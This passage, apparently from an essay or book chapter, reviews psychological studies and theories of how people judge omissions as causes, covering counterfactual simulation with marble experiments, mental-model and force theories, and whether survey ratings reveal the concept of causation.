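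*Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (Henne, 2019) proposes a counterfactual explanation for the difference in how people judge actions and omissions as causes. When someone acts, it seems normal to imagine that they hadn't, but when someone does nothing, it seems less normal to imagine any particular thing they might have done. So people are more likely to notice when an outcome depended on an action than when it depended on an omission.

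But this can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for actions sometimes reverses. People tend to judge one person's action more causal than another's inaction when the outcome required both, but the inaction more causal when either would have been enough. A small change to the explanation can accommodate this. Imagining a different choice makes a factor seem important if the outcome would not have happened, and irrelevant if it would have happened anyway. People imagine alternatives to actions more readily, so actions seem more causal when both factors were needed and less causal when either was enough. Henne acknowledges that the original explanation can't account for some newer findings and that a more recent model can.

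These results bear on whether omissions are causes in a lesser sense. If people had a weaker notion of causation for omissions, we would expect them to rate all omissions lower, including Rachel's failure to brake. The reversal is especially hard to explain on that view.

### Simulating what didn't happen

Psychologists also study how people make these judgments. *Marbles in Inaction*, by Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, starts with a motorist who drives past a crashed car and later learns that its driver died for lack of medical help. One puzzle is why we cite this motorist's failure to stop and not the Queen of England's. Another is what would have happened if the motorist had stopped, since he might have given competent help or panicked and made things worse. Their model addresses the second puzzle, which Barry's broken sprinkler also raises.

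According to the model, people judge how far x caused y by estimating

P(y′ ≠ y | S, do(x′)).

Here S is what actually happened, do(x′) is an intervention that replaces x with an alternative x′, and y′ is the outcome that would have followed. If x is an action, x′ is usually its absence, but if x is an omission, x′ could happen in countless ways, so the model samples them.

Suppose marble B rolls through a gate while marble A stays still. Did B go through because A didn't hit it? The model answers as follows:

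1. Choose a time for A to start moving, a direction and a speed.
2. Work out whether A would have hit B, and discard the case if not.
3. Record whether B would still have gone through the gate.
4. Repeat for many combinations, and find the proportion in which B would have missed.

If we know nothing about how the marbles usually move, this proportion is about a half. If B actually missed the gate, the corresponding proportion is much lower, because few random collisions would have knocked B through it. Expectations change both proportions. If A belongs to a player whose job is to keep B out, we should imagine a good attempt with a small error in the aim rather than a random flick.

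Stephan and colleagues showed animations of such marbles to 476 people. Some rated how strongly they agreed that B went through the gate or missed it because A didn't hit it. Others estimated the chance that a collision would have changed the outcome. As the model predicted, both the ratings and the estimates depended on whether B had gone through or missed. *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission* (Gerstenberg and Stephan, 2021) likewise reports that people judge an omission more causal the more certain they are that the outcome would have been different.

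The HP definition treats such cases differently. If A's variable has a value for every way of hitting B, then A's staying still is a cause of B's missing the gate even if only one lucky collision would have sent B through. On the simulation model, the judgment depends on how many of the collisions we would naturally imagine send B through. Halpern and Pass wanted a similar verdict for Bob, who could have defused the bomb only by guessing a 100-digit code, and the marble experiments suggest that most people would agree with them. A modeller could get closer to these judgments by leaving very unlikely successes out of the variable's range.

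The simulation model doesn't exclude Putin, though. Its formula is conditional on the omitted action taking place, so it makes no difference how unlikely the action was. If Putin waters the plant in any ordinary way, it lives, so his omission gets as high a rating as Billy's. Gerstenberg and Stephan say that expectations affect which counterfactuals people consider, which may explain why nobody thinks of Putin. But people who are asked about him have to consider the possibility, and most would presumably still deny that his omission was a cause.

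### Mental models and forces

Bello and Khemlani (2015), in *A model-based theory of omissive causation*, propose that people think about causes by picturing possibilities one at a time. "The lack of water causes flowers to die" allows three possibilities:

- the flowers get no water and die;
- they get water and live;
- they get water and die of something else.

On this theory, people normally keep only the first in mind because holding several at once takes effort. On a rival theory, the contrast view, people represent the first two together from the start. Bernstein's account of omissions suggests a similar view, although she meant it as a theory of what omissions are, not of how people think.

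Bello, Wasylyshyn and colleagues tested the two theories in *Contrasts in reasoning about omissions*. In their first experiment, 30 people were given problems in which, for example, the absence of a certain part causes a machine to fail, the machine didn't fail, and they had to work out what follows. The correct answer is that the part was present, which should be easy for anyone who already has the contrasting possibility in mind. People got 55% of these problems right, compared with 72% when the first sentence was about the presence of a part. This isn't a very strong objection to the contrast view, because negations make any reasoning harder and could have hidden the benefit of having the contrast in mind.

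In the second experiment, which is more convincing, researchers gave 31 people statements about absences and asked them to list what was possible if each statement was true. People listed the absence with the effect on 85% of trials, the presence without the effect on 69%, and the presence with the effect on 47%. They listed the absence without the effect, which the statement seems to rule out, on 19%. If people always had the first two possibilities in mind, they should have listed them about equally often. *Much Ado About Nothing* reports that people also tend to list certain possibilities earlier and faster than others, as the mental-model theory predicts.

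These experiments test how people interpret general statements, so they don't show how people decide whether a particular omission caused a particular death. Someone who hears "the lack of water killed it" may at first picture only a dry, dead plant, but still imagine the plant being watered when asked whether Billy caused its death.

The theory also doesn't explain why people deny that Putin's omission was a cause. Dependence theories count a huge number of omissions as causes, which Bello and Khemlani say "does not vex psychologists" because human minds are finite and can't consider them all. This explains why people don't bring up Putin, but not why participants denied that Kate's omission broke the machine, since they had just read about her in the story.

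Wolff et al. (2010) propose a third theory, that people represent causes as forces, with a direction and a size, that push something towards an outcome or away from it. An absent event exerts no force, but Wolff and his colleagues argue that omissions still fit the theory because causation by omission always involves double prevention. For example, when a man pushes aside a jack that is holding up a car, the lack of a jack causes the car to fall because he has removed the force that was preventing the fall.

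Stephan and colleagues object that this is too restrictive. A lack of rain can cause a drought, but it is hard to describe this as the removal of a force. The theory does allow for an "anticipated force" that never arrives, which would cover both the rain and Billy's watering, since Suzy had good reason to anticipate it. It would also exclude Putin, but the difference between the two men would then lie in what Suzy had reason to anticipate rather than in the forces.

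*Much Ado About Nothing* raises a different objection. If we hear that not doing his homework caused a boy to fail a class, we infer that he neglected the homework before he failed. In two experiments, nearly all participants drew inferences like this from causal statements about omissions. Force vectors record directions and sizes but not times, so the theory can't explain these inferences. Its defenders could presumably add times to the vectors, but the objection shows that forces alone don't capture everything people understand by such statements.

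### From ratings to causes

Danks, Rose and Machery (2013), in *Demoralizing causation*, warn against drawing broad conclusions from studies of norms and causation, because the studies rely on one narrow type of data about one kind of causal thinking. Much of the evidence about omissions has the same limitation. People read a few sentences about a plant, a machine or a collision and give their judgment on a scale. These studies don't show whether people would make the same distinctions if they had to predict what would happen or learn about causes by observation.

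The verdicts may also reflect something other than people's idea of causation. Some psychologists think people want to blame Professor Smith and so exaggerate his causal role. The short-circuit case seems to count against this, because nobody thinks a wire is morally at fault. But Clarke and colleagues point out that we do say a faulty part is "to blame". A better reply is that people also favour the norm-breaking event as the cause when the outcome is good and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

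Alternatively, "caused" in ordinary speech may mean something close to "was responsible for". *Following the FAD* tested Halpern and Pearl's 2005 theory and two theories that add normality, including Halpern and Hitchcock's, on several variations of a simple story, and all three failed to match what people said. The paper proposes a remedy that works only for the two theories with normality and draws on the idea that ordinary causal claims are closely tied to responsibility. If that idea is right, people who deny that Putin's omission caused the plant's death may mean that he isn't responsible for it, and Lewis could agree with them.

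The experiments are more useful for testing philosophers' explanations of people's supposed mistakes. Beebee holds that people who call omissions causes are confusing causation with explanation. Henne and colleagues reasoned that, if so, careful thinkers should make this mistake less often. They gave 148 economics students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some students then said whether Kate's omission caused the machine to break down, and others said whether the machine broke down because she didn't oil it. Those who did well on the test were no less likely to call her omission a cause. In an earlier experiment with 113 philosophy students, norms also influenced their judgments regardless of how they did on the test.

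Henne and colleagues think this counts against Beebee, though they admit that failing to find a difference is weak evidence. The evidence is even weaker because three trick questions don't measure whether someone can tell a cause from an explanation. The experiment's other result fits Beebee's view rather well. The mean was 10.73 out of 14 for the causal question and 10.63 for the question with "because", as we would expect if people don't distinguish between them. But norms affected the answers in this experiment too, so Beebee still has to say that people mistake unhelpful explanations for false ones.

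How much these experiments show about causation itself depends on what a concept is. Clarke and colleagues describe two views. On the first, a concept has a structure that fixes exactly what it applies to. So if people's concept of causation includes norms, then causation involves norms, and Lewis, who said he was analysing the concept, got it wrong. On the second, a concept is part of a person's theory of the world, which can be false. Experiments then show what people believe about causation, just as a survey might show what they believe about gravity.

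Henne and colleagues prefer something like the first view, because they think that how people use the word "causation" helps determine what it refers to. That is plausible, but people don't all use the word in the same way. Even if use settles the meaning, we still have to decide how to interpret the answers of the fifth of participants who said that Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and the third or more who counted Greta's conduct as a cause. They may have made a mistake, or they may use the word as Lewis did, and we can't determine which from a survey that only counts them.

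Researchers could check whether people stand by their answers by using the test from the case of Roger's scraped knee. They would remind people that the plant would have lived if Putin had watered it, then ask whether, strictly speaking, his omission was a cause after all. If most people changed their minds, Lewis's explanation of their first answer would be much more plausible. If they didn't, Lewis would have to say that they are wrong even on reflection. He could still say this, but the way people talk would support his view less.
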